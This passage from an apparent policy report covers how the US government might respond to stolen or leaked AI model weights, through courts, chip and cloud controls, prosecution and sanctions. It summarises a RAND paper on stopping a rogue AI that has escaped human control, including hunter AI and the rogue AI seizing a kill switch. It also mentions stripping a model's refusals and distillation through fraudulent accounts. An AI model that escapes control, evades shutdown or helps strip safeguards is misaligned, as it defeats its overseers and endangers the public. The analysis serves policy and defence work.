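The government could still win, because courts treat a restriction more leniently when it targets what code does rather than the ideas it conveys. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a hacker magazine had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that code can be partly expressive, but it upheld an order forbidding the magazine to post the program or knowingly link to it. Similar reasoning could support an order against distributing one dangerous set of weights.

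A judge might instead decide that the order targets content, for example because officials object to the biological information a model can provide. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn order. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations. The government didn't have to prove that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think an argument about AI and biological weapons would fit this precedent better than one about losing control of AI, which some judges might find too abstract.

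### Stopping publication in advance

The strictest test applies to a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper even though the documents had been leaked. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

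The government faced a similar test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that the right to speak is worth little to people who lose their lives. While the case was on appeal, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the judge had been right.

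The judge's order against *The Progressive* did not bind other newspapers, and an order against sharing leaked weights would have the same weakness. A court can bind only the people named in a case and those who knowingly work with them. That is enough if one person has the file and is about to post it, but not if thousands of strangers have it.

Delay also weakens the government's legal argument. On the first day, officials can tell a judge that one upload would make a dangerous model public forever. A week later, the uploader's lawyer can argue that one more copy would do little harm because anyone can already get the file. The government would then have to show that this upload would still add to the harm, perhaps because the uploader has removed the model's refusals or made it small enough to run on cheaper computers.

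In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought courts might find the danger from AI too speculative because nobody had demonstrated AI causing destruction. Officials now have more evidence, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the breaches at South Korean banks, but they would still have to connect that kind of harm to the leaked model. Test results from before the theft would help a lot, because a judge may have to decide within hours.

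A narrow order would have the best chance in court. It could name the person and the files, last only a few days until a full hearing, and leave the person free to write about the leak or the model's weaknesses. Mark and Scher recommend similar protections for a licensing system, including clear standards, quick decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. An order against "spreading the model" in any form would be easier to challenge because it might cover a news story that quotes the model's answers.

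An order of this kind helps with the traced copy mainly if the thief has already given the weights to one other person whom investigators can identify, such as a journalist or a possible buyer. It has no practical effect on a foreign intelligence service. After a public leak, a ban could persuade American companies, universities and hosting services to delete their copies, since they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. This would reduce the number of copies, but a person planning a serious attack is unlikely to give up the model because of a ban.

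### Finding which weights American companies run

Companies can delete a leaked model only if they know they have it. If a supplier has built a product on renamed weights, its customers could be running an altered version of a stolen model without realizing it.

The government knows little about even the legal use of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month joint investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee reported that American companies use these models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees requested documents and briefings from three companies and also received classified briefings.

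All three companies had built Chinese models into their operations. Airbnb used models from Alibaba for customer support, and DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The third company, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, had built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported. Customers could not tell from the name Composer 2 that it was built on a Moonshot model.

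The best public numbers come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. The committees cautioned that such data could "drastically understate" the total. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers doesn't send requests through OpenRouter or pay for each one, so there are no billing records to count.

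A stolen model would be harder to find than the Chinese models used by Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, which were using them legally and explained to Congress how they used them. A company that knew it was running stolen weights would have a strong reason to lie. But the committees were not trying to locate every copy, and most large companies would probably search their systems quickly if the FBI told them that a particular model was stolen and dangerous.

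The government can act faster on its own computers. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek's models from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Officials could issue a similar order for a leaked model without deciding whether privately held weights count as speech, because the order would only cover software the government uses. The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work. Agencies would still have to find models that their contractors had adapted and renamed.

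To make such searches easier, the committees recommended an AI bill of materials (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). It lists the models and other components in a product. After a leak, a hospital or bank could check its lists for the stolen model and any model built on it. The check would fail if a supplier hid where its weights came from, so a buyer with important systems to protect would also want to compare the product's weights with the developer's original.

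Broader bans would be more contentious. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that American officials mostly agree that the spread of Chinese open-weight models is a threat but disagree about what to do. Many companies depend on those models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Few would depend on a stolen American model in the first days after the theft, so an order to delete it then would cause little disruption. If companies have spent a year building products on an altered version, finding and replacing it could take months of work.

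## Cutting off the computers and networks a stolen model needs

Someone who has stolen weights still needs chips to run them on, electricity and, if the chips are rented, a network connection. These needs are the best reason to think the government can still act once a model has spread. Anyone can copy a file for almost nothing, but very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, also keep records of who pays for them. If officials could keep a holder from getting suitable chips, they wouldn't need to find the file to stop that person from running the model.

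### How many chips each use takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. That fits the model and leaves 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results of the conversations it is handling. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $17,500 a month, which an organized criminal group could easily pay.

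A thousand copies would need 8,000 chips, and training a successor would take even more. An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. If the holder wanted to use 10²⁶ operations for training, the threshold in California's SB 53, one chip would need about 7,900 years. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips.

| Use | H200 chips | Cost at $3 per chip per hour |
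|---|---|---|
| Running one copy | 8 | $17,500 a month |
| Running 1,000 copies | 8,000 | $17.5 million a month |
| Training a successor in three months | 32,000 | About $210 million in total |

The $3 price is an assumption, but the last figure is close to the nearly $200 million RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra. A successor meant to beat the best models of 2026 would probably cost more.

One server is enough for some of the worst uses. A group that wants help with a biological weapon may need answers to a few thousand questions, which one copy of the model can provide. One copy can also handle several conversations at once, so it could run AI agents against several hospitals or banks. Attacking thousands of organizations in the same week would take many more chips.

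A state that wants to speed up its AI research needs the most chips. To get the full benefit, it would need enough to run many copies of the model, plus more for the experiments those copies propose. Banerjee notes that Russia, for example, lacks the chip infrastructure of a company like OpenAI. A chip shortage would therefore limit how much a state could speed up its research long before it stopped the state from using the model at all.

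The number of chips needed to run a given model is also falling. The same model needs 13 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, but only four of the newer Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. A patient holder may not need AI chips at all, because an ordinary server with enough main memory can run the model slowly. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so they run faster on such a server than their size suggests.

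### Finding the model at a cloud company

Suppose investigators think a thief is running the model on rented American chips but don't know which ones. They could ask each large cloud company to look for customers who rented at least eight suitable chips after the theft and soon afterward loaded about a terabyte of data. Customers with new accounts or hidden internet addresses would be treated as more suspicious. The companies already have most of this information to bill customers and manage their networks.

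Cloud companies know little about what a customer's software is doing. A stolen model running on eight chips uses about as much memory, power and network capacity as a legal open-weight model of the same size. Training a large model is easier to notice, because thousands of chips run under heavy load for weeks and constantly exchange data. To distinguish stolen weights from legal ones, a cloud company would have to inspect the customer's files or the server's memory. The customer can encrypt the files, and some cloud companies rent out chips with protected memory that even their own staff can't read. This hardware can help developers protect their weights from theft, but a thief can also use it to hide stolen weights from the cloud company.

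Within minutes, a cloud company can close an account that breaks its terms of service. Federal privacy law limits what the company may tell the government about a customer without a warrant or other legal process, but makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. In June 2026, two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This might reassure a company that has already noticed something odd, but voluntary reporting wouldn't require companies to look for misuse.

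It is harder for the government to compel a company to cut off a customer if agents can't yet show a judge that the customer has the stolen model. The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute for a warrant. Under a priority order for cloud computing, the company would choose which customers to displace, and it probably wouldn't choose the thief. Officials might try to use the act's allocation power to withhold chips from companies that don't meet certain conditions. The Institute for Law & AI considers that use unprecedentedly aggressive, and no administration has used the power since the end of the Cold War.

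Identity checks would make the first search more useful, because a shortlist of customers is little help if half the names are false. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some who train large models, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Even a strict rule would miss an American thief, and a foreign intelligence service could rent through a real company with real documents. The checks would work best against people who haven't had time to set up a convincing front.

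### The new rule on renting chips abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, went further in November 2026 by issuing an interim rule to keep companies in restricted countries from renting the advanced chips they can't lawfully buy. In its announcement, BIS (2026) wrote that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

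Companies in China had been renting advanced chips in nearby countries. An October 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The rule didn't expressly mention chips in other countries that Chinese companies used over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered these rentals all along.

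Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to a company from a restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among these countries. The rule also covers these companies' subsidiaries and access through an intermediary. A data center that starts providing this much computing power after it receives the chips also needs permission. Centers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license.

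The rule also makes suppliers ask about their customers' customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks who owns or controls the companies it serves. If the center won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. After a theft, these records could help investigators find a state-owned company behind an unfamiliar name.

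But the threshold is much too high to stop someone from running a stolen model. It equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch figures cited by The Vanguard USA. A company could rent 93 servers with eight chips each without reaching it, enough to run 93 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Training a successor with 10²⁶ operations on the same chips would take more than ten years, so the rule is much better suited to limiting training. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, which is true for a data center that rents out thousands of chips.

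The rule has other gaps. It depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so a criminal group that rents through a company in an unrestricted country may escape it. It also applies to chips that suppliers export or transfer abroad, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company renting chips that never leave a data center in Virginia. The Cloud Security Act raises concerns about American cloud companies for this reason.

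A court might also reject part of the rule, because it departs from Commerce's earlier advice that remote access is not an export. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, the bill meant to settle the question. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by that November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

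While BIS tightened the controls on chips, its new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including the unenforced control on model weights. This changes little in practice, but that control was the clearest legal basis for treating the weight files themselves as a controlled export. Without it, officials would probably have to rely on a private letter like the one they sent Anthropic.

### Chips the holder already has

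Export controls limit how many chips a foreign holder can buy in the future, but a stolen model can run on chips already in the country. Some of those chips arrived legally. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that the US government allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, the chip in the example above, to Chinese customers until Nvidia stopped selling it there. Other chips may have been smuggled. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The November rule tries to make smuggling harder by requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts companies headquartered in the US.

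China also makes its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Even if each copy of the stolen model needed twenty, those chips could run 28,600 copies. Other Chinese companies want the chips too, but the state could divert them to a model it valued highly.

In the Townhall column, a former congressman uses the Huawei figure to argue against tighter controls. He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and he now believes the restrictions encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. Chip controls may be having a similar effect, although China would probably want its own chip industry anyway. The immediate problem for a government planning for a theft is that controls become less effective as the holder's own chip supply grows, whatever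 the cause.

Congress may soon add location checks. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to include a way to track their location or monitor inventory. Eastland reported that, by early December 2026, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law. The same was true of the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies.

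A server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which shows that the reply came from the right chip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers from the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the location to a region, though a slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is.

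The chip industry has called such mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. Nvidia nonetheless announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The requirement is a useful test of whether large customers will accept tracking, but a smuggler with eight chips has good reason to refuse the software or disconnect the server from the internet. Officials can infer from a missing reply that something may be wrong with the chip, but this doesn't switch the chip off. Even a correct location doesn't show which model the chip is running.

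### Electromagnetic pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AI

If officials can't find the chips running a model, they could in theory try to disable all the computers or networks it might use. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three ways to do this when an AI has escaped human control, may spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might carry out quickly, worldwide and without help, so he left out local ones such as cutting power to a data center.

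The most violent of these measures is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The military would explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating a sudden electric field that would produce damaging voltages in wires and circuits. The field could peak at 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna. Longer cables pick up more energy.

Vermeer doubts that this would destroy the right computers. A windowless building with metal siding can reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may have similar protection. One explosion produces a field above 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions, which the military would have to space out to let the atmosphere recover. The pulses could wreck the power grids that people need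 to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that cutting the power is probably better when officials know which data centers to target.

An electromagnetic pulse is a poor way to stop someone from using stolen weights. An unplugged hard drive in a metal cabinet would probably survive because it has no long cables to pick up the pulse. Its owner could restart the model with eight working chips and a generator, while nearby hospitals might still have no electricity.

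Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. It would be a much larger version of the network lockdowns that players considered in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues. Vermeer describes three methods, which attack different parts of the internet:

- Networks use the border gateway protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks are outside the United States, and automatic systems might undo the changes.
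- The domain name system turns names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. Without those servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but software that already had the numerical addresses could keep communicating.
- Workers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could travel over satellites and private lines, and a complete physical shutdown would be impossible in any useful time.

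Any of these would interrupt banking, emergency services and factory controls. Vermeer thinks the first two might work temporarily if an AI depended on the same systems as people, but a capable AI might not. None of the three would delete the AI. For stolen weights, a shutdown could interrupt a download or cut off people using rented chips. It would not stop someone with a server in the same room from asking the model for help with a biological weapon, or stop people from carrying copies on hard drives.

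His third option is to release specialized "tool AI" against the rogue one. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. Another, the hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. The hunter/killer could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But making the hunter/killer independent enough to win might also make it hard to control. People could stop the digital vermin afterward with a kill switch, though the rogue AI might find and use the switch first.

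Vermeer considers tool AI more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative. The paper is a preliminary analysis without experiments, and its conclusions rest largely on reasoning about what a very capable AI could do. People hiding a stolen model would be difficult targets for a different reason, which is that they can keep it on a computer with no internet connection, where neither kind of tool could reach it. A tool that did spread would have to break into computers in many countries, most of them owned by people who had never heard of the model.

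### The president's power over American networks

The most direct legal basis for an order to shut down American networks is section 606(d) of the Communications Act, which covers communication by wire. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can close wire facilities or put them under government control. Congress added the section in January 1942, when the main wire networks carried telephone calls and telegrams, but the Act defines wire communication broadly enough that the power could extend to fiber-optic lines and exchange points.

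A theft by a hostile state that was preparing to use the model in an attack might meet the requirement of war or a threat of war. An anonymous upload to a file-sharing network probably wouldn't, however dangerous the model was. Section 606(c), the power over radio devices, also covers other national emergencies, but the Institute for Law & AI ranks it among the less promising powers for overseeing AI. Closing networks would silence millions of people who had nothing to do with the theft, so the government should expect a First Amendment challenge. It would also owe the networks' owners compensation.

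Both powers apply only within American jurisdiction. The president might be able to make American networks withdraw their routes, which Vermeer thinks could isolate the United States from the rest of the internet. Copies abroad and on private computers in the United States would keep running. If officials know which building holds the model, an ordinary court order to the building's internet provider is faster, and it is easier to defend.

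### Which uses officials can prevent, and for how long

If agents have traced a stolen copy to a computer the thief is renting, the cloud company can stop all use of that copy within minutes by disconnecting the computer. This may give agents the hours they need to get a warrant. If the thief has already sent the files elsewhere, other cloud companies can watch for a customer who suddenly rents eight suitable chips, but a careful thief could evade them for weeks. If agents have traced the copy to a server the thief owns, cutting the building's power would stop the model at once, but they should do this only when a few more minutes of use would be worse than losing the evidence in the server's memory.

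If a foreign state has the model, how much the United States can do by cutting off computing power depends heavily on which state it is. China has enough chips to run thousands of copies, and American controls could at most delay a large training project or make the state give up other work. Nobody can say with much confidence how long the delay would last, and it will shrink as Huawei makes more and better chips. A poorer state, or a group that it shelters, might have to rent or smuggle nearly all the chips it uses. If cloud companies and chip suppliers cooperated, the United States and its allies could perhaps stop such a holder for years from running thousands of copies or training a successor. But they couldn't count on keeping it from getting a single eight-chip server for even a month. Stopping that server would take something like a cyber operation against the data center, which raises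 different problems.

After a public leak, most people who download a trillion-parameter model won't own the equipment to run it well. If the large cloud companies check unencrypted files for the model and refuse to host it, casual users may have to settle for a smaller or weaker one. But a skilled user can encrypt the files, and anyone with a suitable server doesn't need the cloud companies. Running the model will also get easier each year. Holding it takes 13 of the H100 chips Nvidia introduced in 2022, but only four of the Blackwell Ultra chips it introduced in 2025. Hospitals and software companies might therefore get a few years before large numbers of people can run the model at home, but they should assume that a few dangerous people can run it from the first week.

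## Acting against the thief through courts, sanctions, cyber operations and diplomacy

Cutting off chips can limit how heavily a holder uses a stolen model, but it can't reliably stop someone who needs only one server. Officials can also prosecute the people who took the model or are running it, freeze their money, break into their computers or negotiate with them.

Officials might take any of these actions to punish the thief, to deter the next theft, or to stop people from using this copy. Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the others. A judge can send a thief to prison while someone who bought the weights keeps running the model. A secret cyber operation might wreck the copy, but it deters only people who hear about it. Officials may have to accept a lighter punishment to stop the model's use, for example by offering the thief a shorter sentence in exchange for the location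 of every copy.

### Two crimes and the case of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors would probably rely on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets means taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. It carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one.

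Much of the case against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of both crimes in January 2026, depended on that extra requirement. Ding worked on the systems that join thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer. From May 2022 he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account. During that time he took part in investor meetings for one Chinese startup, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

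An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges (The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). Less than seven months after the verdict, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai only in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

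The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, still above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

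A theft of weights could raise the same problem of proof. An employee who copies a model in March and first speaks to a foreign official in July may not have intended in March to help that official's government. Prosecutors could still charge theft of trade secrets, and the sentence would probably be longer than Ding's. Under federal sentencing guidelines, the recommended sentence depends largely on the owner's loss, which a judge can estimate from the cost of developing the secret. For a frontier model, that cost could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

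An insider who publishes weights out of conviction would be harder to charge. The trade-secret crime requires an economic benefit to someone, and this insider wasn't seeking money. Prosecutors could argue that everyone who got an expensive model for free benefited. They could also try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that it doesn't cover people who misuse files they had permission to open.

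A trial is too slow to stop anyone from using a model. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, about 30 months before he was sentenced. An arrest can help much sooner. In the traced-copy case, a judge could hold the thief in custody or forbid them to use computers, and prosecutors could offer leniency in exchange for passwords and the names of everyone who received the files. Agents should ask early whether the thief has set up a program to publish the weights if nobody logs in for a few days. They can check some of the answers against traffic records, but the thief could omit someone who received the files on a hard drive, since those records wouldn't show the transfer.

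Prosecution is weaker against people abroad. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. But in 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had traveled to Belgium to meet a source from an American aviation company. He was extradited to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Charging a foreign thief therefore has some value even when an arrest looks unlikely, because it makes foreign travel risky. Charges don't affect a copy of the model already running in the thief's country.

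After a public leak, prosecutors could pursue the first uploader and anyone who helped with the theft. They would have a weaker case against people who found the files after the model had stopped being secret. Arresting the uploader early could deter other insiders, but it would not remove the copies already downloaded.

### The hacking tools sold to Operation Zero

Ding took designs and software for AI supercomputers, which a company would need time and money to use. Peter Williams's case is closer to a theft of dangerous weights, because he sold files that the buyer could use to do harm. Williams was a general manager at Trenchant, a division of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Over three years he stole parts of eight zero-day exploits, which are tools that use software flaws the maker hasn't yet fixed.

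He sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, which advertises that it resells such tools to customers including the Russian government. His contracts also promised payments for support after the sale, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison and ordered him to forfeit a house, jewelry and other property.

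That is a substantial punishment, and it may deter other employees with similar access, but it didn't recover the tools. According to the Treasury Department, Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorized user (The Hacker News, *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker*, 2026). Prosecutors told the judge that buyers could have used the tools for anything from fraud and ransomware to attacks on military targets.

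Researchers have since followed another set of hacking tools through several owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone hacking kit with 23 exploits. In February 2025 Google caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of it. That summer, a group that Google suspects of spying for Russia hid the same tools on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China had the whole kit and were using fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

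Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to a passage Schneier quotes in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*. Nobody has established that Williams sold Coruna. Google doesn't mention him and says it's unclear how the kit spread, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

Even without a proven link to Williams, Coruna shows how little control the first owner of a digital weapon may have over it. The kit went from one government's targeted spying to mass theft in under a year. This is a reason to doubt that a foreign-held copy of a model would stay with its first holder, especially if that holder were a broker, who can sell the same file many times. A buyer might pay extra to be the only customer, but has no good way to check that the broker sold to no one else.

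Coruna doesn't work on the latest version of the iPhone's software because Apple has fixed the flaws it used. One of the exploits Google found in February 2025 used a flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier, so it worked only on phones that hadn't been updated. A stolen model would be harder to make obsolete, because its holder could ask it to look for new flaws after Apple fixed the ones it had already found.

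### Freezing money and cutting off suppliers

On the day the judge sentenced Williams, the Treasury and State Departments imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. Treasury also sanctioned four other people and companies. The sanctions freeze all the targets' property within American jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* explains that they also cover any company of which sanctioned parties own at least half.

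These Treasury sanctions rest on IEEPA, the 1977 law on foreign transactions. The president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then issues an executive order describing whom the Treasury may sanction. The Treasury then adds names. A 2015 order on serious cyberattacks covers the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The Treasury has also sanctioned people who trade in stolen information, such as Zhou Shuai, a Shanghai data broker who sold data from American critical infrastructure networks (US Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*).

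Treasury can impose sanctions much faster than prosecutors can win a trial, because officials decide on their own evidence without having to convince a jury. Sanctions can also affect a foreign holder of the weights who will never visit the United States. An American engineer who knowingly helped a sanctioned company run a stolen model would commit a crime, and so would an American cloud provider that knowingly rented chips to that company.

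But IEEPA doesn't let the president regulate the import or export of information and informational materials in any format, such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. If a sanctioned company put a stolen model online for free, an American who downloaded it could argue that the files were informational material. The government could reply with the arguments it would use against treating weights as speech. The exemption would matter much less if Treasury only wanted to freeze the company's bank account.

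After a public leak, it's also unclear whom or what the Treasury would sanction. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Part of the service is software that nobody can alter or remove from its public network. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury couldn't block that part, because something nobody can own or control isn't property. Leaked weights on thousands of computers raise a similar difficulty. The Treasury could still sanction a foreign website that charged for copies, since a website has an owner and probably a bank account.

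The State Department can also use a newer law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, against significant thefts of American trade secrets since 5 January 2023. It applies to foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it. The theft must have contributed materially to a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the US economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one. For a company, the president must choose at least five measures from a list including freezing property, refusing export licenses and cutting off loans. The sanctions on Operation Zero were the first under this law.

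In October 2026 the State Department used it against Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four others. One was MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor that the department said had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company. The other three have links to MiraclePlus. The judge had already found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, but the State Department didn't need to prove that. It could also sanction companies that no prosecutor had charged. A foreign developer who knowingly bought stolen weights could therefore face sanctions even if it had no part in the break-in.

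The same flexibility makes mistakes more likely. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and said it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures". If the State Department sanctioned the wrong company after a theft of weights, it could anger a government whose help it needed to find the real holder.

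Sanctions probably deter companies with foreign business more than they deter people like Zelenyuk. MiraclePlus has backed startups that are considering stock market listings in Hong Kong, and it is trying to get the sanctions lifted. Zelenyuk set up his company in the Emirates, apparently at least partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks. A state that steals a model to use in secret has even less to lose, since its intelligence service doesn't need American investors.

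The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List. Exporters then need a license to send the company goods, software or technology covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and Commerce often refuses. CyberScoop reported that one round of listings aimed to keep Chinese AI and computing companies from helping China's military get advanced computers. Like other chip controls, a listing affects only what a known holder of the weights can buy in the future.

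Commerce put the Chinese developer Zhipu on the list in January 2025. Almost two years later, the House Homeland Security Committee was warning about the cyber abilities of a new Zhipu model. The listing may have made that model more expensive to build, but it didn't stop Zhipu from building it. A listing would be even less likely to keep a company from running a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than building one.

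### How Washington responded to distillation

There is no publicly confirmed case of the US government having to respond to a foreign state running stolen American weights. The nearest recent example is distillation, in which foreign companies copied abilities from American models without taking the weights. The abilities were already abroad by the time federal officials acted, as they would be after a theft of weights.

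In February 2026 Anthropic revealed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so a developer looking at one account at a time might miss the pattern.

The White House responded publicly on 23 April with a memo in which President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of extracting abilities from American models with "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). The State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments (TechRadar, *Extraction and distillation*). China's embassy denied the accusations.

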